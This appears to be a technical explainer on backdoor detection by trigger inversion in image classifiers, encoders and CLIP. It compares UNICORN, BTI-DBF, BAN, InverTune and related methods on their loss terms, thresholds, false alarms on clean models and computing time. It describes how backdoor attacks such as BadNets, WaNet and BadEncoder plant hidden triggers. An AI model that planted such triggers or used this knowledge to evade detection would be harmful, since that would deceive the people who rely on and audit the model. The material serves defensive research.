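The compromised vector lies along the direction in feature space that the trigger affects most, that is, the unit vector u for which adding the trigger changes h(x)·u most. This product measures how far the image's features extend along u. For a single image, u is the direction of h(x̃) − h(x). The benign vector lies along a direction in which the image's content makes a difference but the trigger makes almost none. The assumption is that g returns the target label for every possible A_b if A_c is close to the value that the trigger normally produces.

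Wang and colleagues checked this on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. They kept the compromised part of the features and replaced the benign part with values from 100 random clean images, and the model still gave the target label 95.32% of the time.

These definitions require the injected trigger, which the defender does not have. The search therefore uses the candidate trigger in its place, and learns the mask m′ to mark which features count as compromised:

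A_c = m′ ⊙ h(x̃),  A_b = (1 − m′) ⊙ h(x′),  where x′ ≠ x

ℒ_dis = ℒ( g(A_c, A_b), yₜ ) + ‖m′‖

The features under m′ come from the stamped image, and the rest come from a different clean image. The loss is low when g assigns this mixture to the target label and m′ is small.

In an invented example, a model has only four features and the label under test is "plane". A stamped picture of a car has the features (2, 0, 1, 9), and a clean picture of a frog has (0, 5, 3, 1). If m′ selects only the last feature, the mixture is (0, 5, 3, 9). If the model has a backdoor that depends on the fourth feature, g classifies this mixture as a plane, although three of the four values come from the frog. Suppose the candidate trigger instead works by slightly altering the car's own features, giving (3, 2, 1, 1). The mixture is then still mostly frog whichever single feature m′ selects, and g will probably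 classify it as a frog.

The test depends on limiting m′, by default to 10% of the features. If m′ could select every feature, the mixture would be the features of the stamped image, and the term would repeat the classification loss. With the limit, a small group of features has to be enough to force the label. A natural backdoor that works through a few strong features can also pass this test, even though no attacker planted it.

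Wang and colleagues write this constraint as A_c ⊥ A_b, where ⊥ means that two vectors are at right angles. Taken literally, this would often have no effect, because if every value of m′ is 0 or 1, A_c and A_b are never both non-zero at the same feature, so their product is zero for any trigger and any pair of images. The actual constraint is on how the model classifies the mixture.

The mask is also cruder than the definition, because it can only include or exclude each feature, while a direction can spread across thousands of them. If a trigger raised every feature in a layer slightly and equally, a mask covering a tenth of them would capture only a tenth of the change, and the test could miss a real backdoor.

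### Where to cut the model

UNICORN cuts the model at the last convolutional layer by default, because the features there are the most abstract. Two experiments with related methods support this choice. In one, Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE at five layers of a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of attack. The share of models they correctly classified as backdoored or clean rose steadily, from 86.50% at the ninth layer to 94.00% at the fifteenth and 94.75% at the last.

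The differences were much larger for BTI-DBF, which separates benign from backdoor features in its own way. Xu and colleagues measured how often it found the right target label when they cut the network at different layers:

| Layer | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | IAD | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 94% | 100% | 20% | 32% | 26% |
| 13th | 100% | 90% | 62% | 8% | 78% |
| 15th | 100% | 90% | 100% | 16% | 44% |
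| 17th (last) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The choice of layer hardly matters for simple triggers, but only the last layer works for IAD. Xu and colleagues think networks need more layers to memorise complicated triggers. They recommend the last layer as the default, though they note earlier research in which it was not always the best at separating poisoned images from clean ones.

### Default thresholds and weights

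| Term | Threshold | Weight while the candidate misses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | none | 1, at every step |
| Reconstruction loss | below α = 0.01 | w₁ = 200 |
| Mask size | below β = 10% of the representation | w₂ = 10 |
| SSIM | above γ = 0.85 | w₃ = 10 |
| Disentanglement loss | classification loss of the mixture below δ = 0.5 | w₄ = 1 |

The four weights fall to 0 as soon as the candidate meets the threshold, and return to the values in the table if it misses the threshold again. The threshold δ applies only to the first part of the disentanglement loss, ℒ(g(A_c, A_b), yₜ). The objective has no weight for the 10% limit on m′, so an implementation has to check that limit separately.

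If the classification loss is cross-entropy, a value of 0.5 corresponds to a target-label probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A single image with this loss must get the target label, since no other label can have more than 39%. But a batch can average 0.5 even if some of its images get other labels. For example, the average is about 0.5 when nine mixtures have a target-label probability of 99% and one has 0.7%, and the model almost certainly gives that last one a different label.

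One step of the search, with invented values, shows how the weights work. Early on, suppose that the classification loss is 1.20, the reconstruction loss is 0.03, the mask covers 12% of the representation and the SSIM score is 0.90. The mixture has a classification loss of 0.80 and m′ covers 8% of the features, so ℒ_dis is 0.88. Only SSIM meets its threshold. With both mask sizes written as fractions, the total is

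1.20 + 200 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.12 − 0 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.88 = 9.28

With the weights at this step, lowering the reconstruction loss by 0.001 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the classification loss by 0.2. Shrinking the mask by one percentage point is equivalent to lowering the classification loss by 0.1. The optimiser will therefore make the trigger somewhat less effective if this improves the reconstruction enough. The total loss gives no incentive to preserve the SSIM score, so the score may fall.

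Many steps later, the classification loss might be 0.15, the reconstruction loss 0.008, the mask 9% and ℒ_dis 0.43, of which 0.35 comes from the mixture. These all meet their thresholds, but SSIM has dropped to 0.82. The total is now

0.15 − 10 × 0.82 = −8.05

The next few steps mainly restore the resemblance to the original. Once SSIM reaches 0.86, its weight returns to 0. If the classification loss has risen to 0.20 by then, the total is 0.20. The candidate is better, but the total has risen by more than 8 because it no longer includes the negative SSIM term. A defender should therefore track the five terms separately instead of using the total to judge progress or choose the best candidate.

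When the candidate meets all four thresholds, only the classification loss remains, so the search tries only to raise the success rate until this pushes another term back over its threshold. Neural Cleanse instead keeps shrinking the mask, which is why it can compare mask sizes across labels. UNICORN's loss does not favor a mask of 3% over one of 9%, so the final mask size is weak evidence of whether a label has a backdoor.

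Switching the weights on and off could make the search unstable, particularly with two networks and three other parts changing at once. Wang and colleagues plotted all five terms for one CIFAR-10 model with the 1977 filter as its trigger, and reported that the losses fell smoothly. They add that attackers already train image-generating networks and victim models together without trouble. The plots cover only one kind of trigger, and the comparison with attackers is indirect because attackers, unlike defenders, can adjust the victim model to suit the trigger.

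### Searching an encoder that has no labels

The procedure above needs a list of labels, which some models, such as encoders, do not have. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and developers train classifiers on these embeddings. A backdoor in the encoder can pass into the classifiers built on it. In the BadEncoder attack, the attacker trains the encoder to give any picture with the trigger nearly the same embedding as a reference picture of the target class. The attacker also keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to those of a clean encoder, so that the classifiers work normally on them.

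Wang and colleagues adapted UNICORN to this case by replacing the classification loss, so that the search maximises the similarity between the embeddings of the stamped image and one reference picture from the target class. The disentanglement loss also contains a target label and would need a similar substitute, but they describe only the change to the classification loss.

They ran this version on a BadEncoder model for CIFAR-10 whose trigger was a white square. They measured success by training classifiers on the encoder's embeddings for STL10, another set of photographs, and stamping the test images with each trigger.

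| Target class | Injected trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.92% | 99.92% |
| Truck | 99.81% | 99.75% |
| Horse | 94.88% | 91.35% |
| Average | 97.87% | 97.01% |

The recovered trigger was a patch similar to the injected trigger and in the same corner. For airplanes, it worked slightly better than the injected trigger, which can happen because the search optimises directly for success.

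The task was easier than it would be in practice because Wang and colleagues took their reference pictures from the three classes that the attack targeted. A defender who does not know the target would have to try references from many classes, and an encoder does not come with a list of classes. The trigger was also a white square, which needs no transformation, so the result does not show whether the method can recover a filter or a warp from an encoder.

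### InverTune: a mask and pattern for image-text models

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for backdoors in CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and texts in a shared space. CLIP can label a picture by finding the text with the closest embedding, so any text a user supplies can be a label. *InverTune* uses the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates and finds the target label first to avoid running 1,000 searches.

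To find the attacker's target label, the method computes one small perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible when added to all of them. In a backdoored model, the errors tend to land on the target, so the method chooses the label whose share of the predictions grows most. In one model with "mushroom" as its target, the perturbation raised the number of images classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The increase for "mushroom" was much smaller with BadEncoder, at 4.20 percentage points, but the next label, "pillow", gained only 0.58. With a warp trigger, "mushroom" gained 26.38 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained 25.99, so the method only narrowly picked the right label.

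The search for the trigger then uses the Neural Cleanse formula, without P and Q. Its main loss is

ℒ_align = −ln [ exp(sₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where sⱼ is the similarity between the embedding of the stamped image and that of the text for class j, and sₜ is the similarity for the target. This is the cross-entropy of a classifier that has texts as its labels. The constant τ is 0.07, so a text whose similarity is higher by 0.07 gets about 2.7 times the probability.

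Three more terms serve the same purpose as UNICORN's constraints. One is the distance between the embeddings of the stamped and the original image, which discourages the trigger from changing an image's embedding more than necessary. The others are 1 − SSIM and the size of the mask. The four terms have fixed weights of 5, 0.5, 1 and 0.01. In the version they presented at a security conference in 2026, Sun and colleagues explain that the terms are on comparable scales, so adaptive weights are unnecessary. The defender also needs more data than for UNICORN, since Sun and colleagues used 50,000 clean images.

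Sun and colleagues say that the mask and pattern can reconstruct "even global transformations". If this refers to the injected trigger, it conflicts with the argument that one fixed colour per location cannot reproduce a warp. InverTune's mask has a separate value for each colour channel, 150,528 in all for a 224 × 224 image, but these values are the same for every image. For a warp, the search finds a fixed overlay that gets the same label. The conference version describes the aim more modestly, as finding a pattern that activates the backdoor without necessarily copying the original trigger.

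It does well by that standard. The second and third columns below give the success rates of the injected and recovered triggers. The last two columns give the results for the recovered trigger when Sun and colleagues increased the weight on mask size.

| Attack | Injected trigger | Recovered, mask weight 0.01 | Recovered, mask weight 0.05 | Recovered, mask weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (noise patch) | 87.73% | 83.73% | 48.75% | 43.32% |
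| BadEncoder (white patch) | 80.13% | 75.58% | 65.23% | 62.52% |
| BadCLIP (optimised patch) | 98.36% | 89.72% | 59.86% | 20.83% |
| Blend | 96.35% | 90.21% | 20.02% | 10.02% |
| SIG | 82.57% | 76.38% | 12.44% | 0.05% |
| WaNet | 96.18% | 90.81% | 30.06% | 20.03% |

With the default weight, the recovered triggers, including the warp, come within 4 to 9 percentage points of the injected ones. BEAGLE's plain patch did similarly well on a WaNet model.

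Sun and colleagues describe their weights as having low sensitivity, but the mask weight is a clear exception. When this weight is 0.05, the recovered triggers for the three patches still work on about half to two-thirds of images, while those for the three attacks that alter the whole picture work on less than a third. This is expected in pixel space, where imitating a change to the whole picture takes a large mask. InverTune can handle such triggers only with a weak penalty on mask size, which also does less to rule out large patterns unrelated to a backdoor. UNICORN can limit the mask firmly because it can move the change into a representation where a small mask is enough, but it then has to rely on its other constraints to restrict what P and Q do.

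## Choosing the constraints and how strictly to enforce them

UNICORN's search has four constraints, and the defender sets a threshold for each. Thresholds that are too loose can let P and Q learn a general way of fooling classifiers that would also work on clean models, while thresholds that are too strict can rule out the attacker's own trigger.

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests of these choices on an EfficientNet-B0 classifier for CIFAR-10. In one test, they removed the disentanglement loss and measured how often the recovered trigger worked on images not used in the search. In the others, they varied one threshold at a time and measured feature similarity, the cosine similarity between the model's intermediate features under the recovered trigger and under the injected one. A value of 1 means the features point in the same direction. The researchers give no baseline, such as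 the similarity between stamped and clean images, so the differences between settings are more informative than the values themselves.

### Disentanglement

Removing the disentanglement loss made the recovered triggers much less successful for all eight attacks:

| Injected trigger | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.08% | 98.95% |
| Blend | 64.64% | 97.89% |
| SIG | 68.78% | 95.99% |
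| 1977 filter | 63.20% | 92.42% |
| Kelvin filter | 55.42% | 95.54% |
| Moon filter | 70.50% | 91.41% |
| WaNet | 58.82% | 85.93% |
| BppAttack | 70.54% | 95.89% |

Wang and colleagues give the averages as 64.56% and 94.25%, although the eight figures in the first column average 65.00%. The loss matters as much for simple triggers as for complicated ones. Removing it lowered the result by 31 percentage points for the patch and 27 for WaNet.

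It is odd that removing a constraint lowers the success rate, because a less constrained search can reach every solution that the constrained one can. Its best solution should therefore be at least as good on the training images. One possible explanation is that the unconstrained search overfits, learning changes that work on the training images but fail on others, because it has only 100 images to fit the many weights of two UNets. The disentanglement loss makes overfitting harder, because the selected features have to force the label when combined with the features of a different image. The 100 images make 9,900 such pairs, which may act like a larger training set.

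If this is right, success on the 100 search images should be high with or without the loss, and the gap on unseen images should shrink as the defender adds clean images. Wang and colleagues report neither figure. Alternatively, the loss may just help the optimiser by giving the search a second push towards the target label.

The tests of δ, the limit on the mixture's classification loss, agree with the ablation. For the patch, feature similarity was 0.88 at the default limit of 0.5 and 0.87 at 1, but only 0.62 at 5 and 0.56 at 10. If the loss is cross-entropy, a ten-class model that gives every label the same probability has a loss of 2.3. A mixture can therefore meet a limit of 5 without favouring the target label, so limits of 5 and 10 nearly remove the constraint. Limits from 0.5 to 1 seem safe, but Wang and colleagues did not test values between 1 and 5.

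There is less evidence for the assumption behind the loss. The feature-swapping check, which had a 95.32% success rate, covered only a patch trigger on a ResNet18 and used the injected trigger to identify the compromised features. It also does not show that clean models lack features that affect a label this strongly, which matters more for distinguishing clean models from backdoored ones.

BTI-DBF provides separate evidence that a search needs some constraint on features. Xu and colleagues ran it with and without the step that separates benign features from the rest, in 50 trials per attack on CIFAR-10. Without this step, it found the right target label in 68% of trials for BadNets, 24% for WaNet and 22% for IAD. With the step, it found the right label in 100% of trials for all three attacks.

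The disentanglement loss does little for a search that cannot express the trigger. Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse and tried the result on ResNet18 models with the 1977 filter as their trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate rose from 63.63% to 70.35%. Accuracy at telling backdoored models from clean ones rose from 52.5% to 55.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The results for the same filter can be put side by side:

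| Search | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and pattern on pixels (ResNet18) | 63.63% | 70.35% |
| Learned transformation (EfficientNet-B0) | 63.20% | 92.42% |

The two rows come from different networks, so the comparison is rough, though UNICORN also did well on ResNet18, at 96.54%. Unlike a pixel pattern, a learned transformation can represent the filter, but without the loss it did just as badly, so UNICORN seems to need both the transformation and the loss.

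Wang and colleagues considered constraints based on other signs of a backdoor, such as shortcuts in the connections between neurons. Extracting these takes 373 seconds for one ResNet18, compared with 0.36 seconds for computing the disentanglement loss, and the search would have to repeat the extraction at every step.

### Mask size

Unlike Neural Cleanse, UNICORN only requires the mask to stay below a limit, β. The table gives feature similarity at five limits:

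| Injected trigger | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 9 × 9 patch | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 1977 filter | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| WaNet | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| BppAttack | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The mask does not measure the visible size of the trigger. With a limit of 1%, a 3 × 3 patch and a 9 × 9 patch have almost the same similarity, although they cover 0.9% and 7.9% of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The 3 × 3 patch does best with a limit more than ten times its size.

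One reason is that the mask applies to P(x), not to the pixels. P doesn't have to keep the corner of the image in the corner of the representation, or give it the same amount of space. Q then determines how many pixels each masked value affects.

A tight limit probably also makes the search harder, because the search starts with no information about where the mask should go. If the mask is spread evenly over 1,024 positions, each value can be at most 0.01 under the 1% limit, compared with 0.1 under the 10% limit. At 0.01, the edit may be too weak for the optimiser to find which positions matter.

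Raising the limit from 10% to 20% lowered the similarity for every trigger except the 9 × 9 patch. The higher limit lets the search overwrite more of the representation, which presumably gives it more ways to reach the target label that differ from the attacker's.

Wang and colleagues did not test the search without a mask limit. In that case, only the SSIM constraint would rule out a mask of 1 everywhere, which would turn every input into the same picture, Q(t).

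A limit of 10% is a sensible starting point for CIFAR-10. For other datasets or architectures, the visible size of a suspected trigger is a poor basis for choosing the limit.

### SSIM and reconstruction

When Wang and colleagues removed the SSIM constraint, the stamped images became so distorted that it was hard to make out what they showed. They illustrate this with pictures and don't report the effect on the success rate. For the threshold, γ, they report feature similarity:

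| Injected trigger | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 1977 filter | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| WaNet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| BppAttack | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The results are stable at 0.85 and 0.90, but at 0.95 the similarity is 0.06 to 0.13 lower than at 0.90. The paper describes the whole range from 0.85 to 0.95 as stable.

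A strict threshold can exclude the attacker's trigger if the trigger changes the picture too much. This could explain the drop for the filter, but it is less convincing for the patch. SSIM is an average over many small windows, usually 11 × 11 pixels. With one window centred on each pixel, a 3 × 3 patch in the corner touches 64 of the 1,024 windows. Even if all 64 scored 0, the average would be about 0.94, and in practice those windows would score higher.

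The reconstruction error may account for the rest. UNICORN passes the whole stamped image through P and Q, so any blurring or colour shift they introduce lowers SSIM even far from the patch. At a threshold of 0.95, this error could use up most of the permitted drop in SSIM and leave little for the trigger.

The threshold on the reconstruction loss, α, has the least effect. Between 0.005 and 0.1, feature similarity varied by no more than 0.08 for any of the four triggers, and it was best at 0.005 and 0.01. Wang and colleagues did not remove this constraint altogether. Without it, P and Q could produce the whole trigger by themselves, but the SSIM constraint would still limit them. That may be why loosening α does so little harm.

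The defaults of 0.85 for SSIM and 0.01 for reconstruction are therefore reasonable if the implementation scales pixels and measures distance as Wang and colleagues did. A defender who writes new code should look at Q(P(x)) for a few clean images before trusting the 0.01 threshold.

### How many clean images

A few clean images per class are enough for the search, at least by the same measure of feature similarity:

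| Injected trigger | 2 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1977 filter | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| WaNet | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| BppAttack | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Five images per class are enough for the patch, while the filter and BppAttack need ten. More images bring almost no improvement. Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF with larger sets, from 1% to 9% of the CIFAR-10 training data (50 to 450 images per class). It already worked well with 1% and improved as the set grew.

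### When the default settings flag every model

All of these sensitivity tests used backdoored models, so they show which settings best recover a real trigger but not how those settings affect clean models. When Xu and colleagues compared UNICORN with their own method, BAN, UNICORN's default settings produced triggers that could make any model predict the label under test, so it flagged every model as backdoored, including the clean ones. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the defaults had flagged only one clean model in 20.

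Xu and colleagues therefore changed the bounds. They report a "loss std bound" of 0.5, an "SSIM loss bound" of 0.1 and a "mask size" of 0.01. These look like settings from the code, and they do not map neatly onto the thresholds in the UNICORN paper:

| BAN's setting | Possible counterpart | Default in the UNICORN paper | Change, if they correspond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size = 0.01 | β, or the limit on the feature mask m′ | 10% for both | Ten times stricter |
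| SSIM loss bound = 0.1 | γ, if the SSIM loss is 1 − SSIM | SSIM above 0.85, a loss below 0.15 | Stricter, SSIM above 0.90 |
| Loss std bound = 0.5 | None with a similar name | – | Unclear |

Xu and colleagues write that they "slightly increase" the threshold values, but the numbers in the first two rows would have gone down. The defaults in the code may differ from those in the paper, or the phrase may mean only that they made the constraints stricter.

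The names "mask size" and "loss std bound" also appear in RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), the code for Wang and colleagues' earlier method. That code applies the mask to intermediate features and takes the features outside it from other images, much as UNICORN does with m′. If "mask size" means the same thing in UNICORN's code, BAN's value of 0.01 limits the feature mask, whose size Wang and colleagues did not vary in their tests. If it limits the image mask instead, Xu and colleagues ran UNICORN at the setting where it recovered triggers least faithfully, with similarities of 0.38 to 0.54, and their results for UNICORN would partly reflect that setting.

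Xu and colleagues had the opposite problem with FeatureRE. Its defaults were too strict to find even a BadNets patch, so they loosened several bounds, including raising the mask size to 0.06 (the default in RUSSS's code is 0.03). Two methods from the same group needed opposite corrections on the same collection of models, so published thresholds may not carry over to models someone else trained.

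It is unclear why UNICORN's results differ. Xu and colleagues gave the search 500 clean images instead of 100 and ran it for 40 rounds per class. A longer search on more data could find stronger general-purpose triggers, but they did not test this. The BTI-DBF experiments also used UNICORN's default settings, and no such problem was reported. But they tested only whether each method found the right target label in backdoored models, so they could not have revealed false alarms on clean models.

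### Faithful triggers or fewer false alarms

Loose constraints let UNICORN reproduce a warp or a filter, but they also let it find transformations that fool a clean model. Tightening the bounds reduces false alarms on clean models, but bounds that are too tight distort or exclude the real trigger. In BAN's tests with the new bounds, UNICORN still wrongly flagged 20 of 60 clean models and now missed some backdoored ones.

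How much this matters depends on the defender's goal. Strict bounds suit a defender who only needs to detect a backdoor, because the recovered trigger need not resemble the injected one as long as the search succeeds on backdoored models and fails on clean ones. A defender who wants to repair the model or find out what the attacker did needs a faithful trigger, and Wang and colleagues' sensitivity tests are the better guide for that. Defenders could therefore search every label with strict bounds and then repeat the search with looser ones for any label that stands out, though neither paper tests this combination.

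Defenders also need to check the bounds against models they know to be clean or backdoored. A defender with a trusted model of the same architecture can run the search on it and tighten the bounds until the search fails for most labels. The defender can then plant a simple backdoor in a copy of that model and check whether the tightened search still finds it. Without a trusted model, a defender can still count the labels for which the search succeeds. The attacks in these experiments have a single target label, so if the search succeeds for nine or ten labels out of ten, the bounds are most likely too loose.

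### BTI-DBF: one distance bound and an unlimited feature mask

BTI-DBF has fewer constraints to set. Its generator G must satisfy ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ, which keeps the altered image close to the original and replaces UNICORN's SSIM, mask and reconstruction constraints. Xu and colleagues also enforce this bound more abruptly. While G(x) is within the bound, they train G on its feature objective. When G(x) is outside, they drop that objective and reduce only the distance until the bound holds again. UNICORN instead keeps its classification loss at every step and adds penalties to it.

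Xu and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, and BTI-DBF identified target labels best between 0.2 and 0.3. Performance could drop at lower or higher values, as with UNICORN's mask limit and SSIM threshold. How much change τ allows depends on how the distance is calculated. Xu and colleagues give the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences, as an example. For a 32 × 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.3 on this norm allows an average change of about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255. If the code averages the squared differences before taking the root, the same bound allows about 77 levels.

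The feature mask has no limit at all. BTI-DBF chooses it by minimising

ℒ( g(h(x) ⊙ m), y ) − ℒ( g(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y )

where y is the image's correct label, h and g are the two parts of the model, as before, and m is now a mask over features. Xu and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method sets the proportion of benign features by itself, so the defender need not choose one.

The formula also shows why the mask tends to fill with ones. If every value of m is 1, the first term is the model's ordinary loss on clean images, which is already small. In the second term, the classifier receives only zeros. In one CIFAR-10 example from BAN, the loss on the remaining features was then 2.30, the loss of a ten-class model that gives every label the same probability. A mask of all ones therefore does well on the objective even though it separates nothing.

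Leaving backdoor features out of the mask improves the objective only if they do worse than this, by strongly predicting a wrong label. They did in BAN's BppAttack model, with a loss of 2.78. The features of a BadNets patch are weaker, and the unlimited mask covered 98% of the total. The detection results follow the same pattern, with BTI-DBF flagging all 20 BppAttack models but only 5 of 20 with a BadNets patch and none of 20 with a blend.

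The replacement step from BAN adds the penalty λ₁·|m| to this objective. In the BadNets model, the mask shrank from 98% of the features to 28%. The repaired method flagged 18 of the 20 BadNets models and all 20 of the blend models.

With the penalty, the defender again has to choose a setting, λ₁, and the size of the mask is very sensitive to it. In BAN's example, the mask covered 96% of the features at λ₁ = 0.7, 7% at 0.8 and 0.3% at 0.9. Xu and colleagues use 0.75, which they choose by watching the size of the mask. A defender can do this without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

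## How much computing time the search takes

By one independent measurement, a full UNICORN search of a CIFAR-10 model takes at least 20 minutes on a single graphics card (GPU). The search tests every label separately, so the time rises quickly for models with more classes. It is roughly

time ≈ number of labels × steps per label × time per step

### What each factor depends on

The number of labels depends on the examined model, and the defender chooses the number of steps. In each step, the search runs P once and Q twice, once for the reconstructions and once for the stamped images. It then runs the examined model on the stamped images and backpropagates through all three networks. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass for P and Q, which are being trained, and about the same as a forward pass for the examined model, which is frozen. Each step therefore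 takes about as much computation per image as nine forward passes through a UNet and two through the examined model, while Neural Cleanse needs only the two through the examined model. The disentanglement loss adds little computation because it reruns only the model's last layers and can reuse stored features for the other clean images.

Larger images make each step slower. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, and a UNet's computation grows in proportion. Many ImageNet classifiers shrink the image in their first few layers, so their computation grows less.

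A model with more classes needs more searches, and each search may also take longer. With ten clean images per class, a defender has 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for a 200-class model. If every round of the search uses all the images, each label takes 20 times as long and the whole scan takes 400 times as long. FeatureRE instead draws a batch of fixed size in each round, which keeps the time per label from growing with the number of images.

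These counts assume that the trigger works on images of every class. If it works on only one source class, the defender has to test every pair of source and target labels, which means 90 pairs for ten classes and 39,800 for 200. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, put the time for such a scan with Neural Cleanse at two weeks for one 1,000-class ImageNet model.

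High memory use can also slow the search by forcing smaller batches. Reconstructing a trigger requires keeping the examined model's activations in memory until the gradient has passed back to the image. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that trigger reconstruction used 8.2 times as much peak GPU memory as its own detector on a DenseNet, but a comparable amount on ResNet18 and on a vision transformer. UNICORN also has to store the activations of its UNets.

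### Measured times

Wang and colleagues report only a relative running time for UNICORN, which took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Their server had six Quadro RTX 6000 GPUs, but they do not say how many the comparison used or how many steps each search ran.

The 20-minute figure comes from the BTI-DBF experiments, also with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF took 60 seconds on one RTX 3090 Ti. Xu and colleagues found it more than 20 times faster than UNICORN, so UNICORN took more than 1,200 seconds, or 120 per label. BTI-DBF was also more than three times faster than the next fastest method, the mask-free search by Tao and colleagues. All the methods had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images. UNICORN uses 100 by default and might have been faster with fewer images.

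Xu and colleagues made a separate comparison for BAN, on a machine with eight GPUs (four RTX A6000 and four RTX A5000). They give these times in seconds, except for the last entry:

| Method | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, 200 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 55.95 | 134.10 | 1,132.85 |
| BTI-DBF | 76.90 | – | 5,792.51 (without pre-training) |
| FeatureRE | 297.74 | 6,053.62 | over 400 hours (estimate) |

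The 76.90 seconds for BTI-DBF is reasonably close to the 60 seconds its developers measured on other hardware. BAN's shorter time may be partly due to the amount of data, since BAN used 1% of the training set and BTI-DBF's default is 5%.

The search time also depends on the examined model's architecture. Changing from ResNet18 to DenseNet121 made BAN 2.4 times slower and FeatureRE 20 times slower. A slower model alone would not explain such a large difference, so FeatureRE probably also needed more steps on the DenseNet.

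Published times for the same method can differ widely. Shen and colleagues measured 221,000 seconds for Neural Cleanse on 1,000-class ImageNet models, or about 221 seconds per label. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report more than eight days for Neural Cleanse on 250 classes, or over 2,700 seconds per label. The ratio of two methods' times on the same machine is therefore more informative than either time alone.

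### Estimates for more classes and larger images

If UNICORN takes 120 seconds per label, its time for larger models can be extrapolated. These are not measurements, and they assume the same image size, hardware and number of steps per label:

| Number of classes | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes |
| 43 (German traffic signs) | 86 minutes |
| 200 | 6.7 hours |

The searches for different labels are independent, so a defender with six GPUs could finish the 200-class scan in a little over an hour, though the total computing would be the same.

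Models with 200 classes usually take larger images, so 6.7 hours is too low for most of them. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the scan would take about two weeks on one GPU. FeatureRE's time grew faster than that, from about 30 seconds per label on CIFAR-10 to more than two hours per label on ImageNet, at least 240 times as long. The ImageNet pictures had 49 times as many pixels, and a 1% sample of the training set contained 5.2 times as many images. Multiplying these gives 255, close to the measured increase, though the match may be partly luck.

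One set of results suggests that the two-week estimate is too high for UNICORN. In the BTI-DBF experiments, Xu and colleagues also ran UNICORN on ImageNet models with 100 classes, for five kinds of attack. If they ran 50 trials per attack, as on CIFAR-10, they needed 25,000 single-label searches. At 120 seconds each, these would take 35 days on their one GPU. If each search took 49 times as long, they would take more than four years. Xu and colleagues must have used much shorter searches or fewer trials, but they do not explain what they did.

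### Tests that were too expensive to run

The computing time these searches need also limits what researchers have tested. To evaluate BAN, Xu and colleagues compared six detection methods on CIFAR-10. On their two larger datasets, Tiny-ImageNet and the 200 ImageNet classes, they compared only BAN and two versions of BTI-DBF. They left out the other methods, including UNICORN, because of the computing time required. As an example, they cited the 400-hour estimate for FeatureRE, which multiplies the time for one class by 200.

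As a result, they counted UNICORN's false alarms only on clean models with ten classes. Wang and colleagues' detection test was also on CIFAR-10. They did recover triggers from models with 200 ImageNet classes, but they knew the true target label, so they had to search for only that label to measure a trigger's success rate.

In the second round of the US TrojAI programme, entrants had 24 hours to scan 144 models, or ten minutes per model. UNICORN would take twice as long to scan a CIFAR-10 model on the hardware used in the BTI-DBF experiments. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that trigger inversion often requires computing and tuning that can make it less feasible for large-scale or real-time use.

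### Dropping unpromising labels early

Most of a scan's computing time is spent on labels that have no backdoor. A defender could run every search briefly and continue only with the most promising labels, but the early results are unreliable. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds. After a short warm-up, the true target label had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models.

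Their K-arm scheduler makes this choice repeatedly instead of once. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label is one machine, or arm, and each play is one round of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on at least 99% of the images, or after ten passes without finding one.

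Every label gets two rounds to start with. After that, the scheduler picks a label at random 30% of the time, and otherwise picks the one with the highest score:

score = (first trigger size − current trigger size) ÷ time spent + 10⁵ ÷ current trigger size

The first part favours labels whose triggers are shrinking quickly and matters most early on, while the second favours labels whose triggers are already small. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would penalise shrinking and contradicts the paper's explanation. Because some picks are random, a label that starts badly can still be chosen later.

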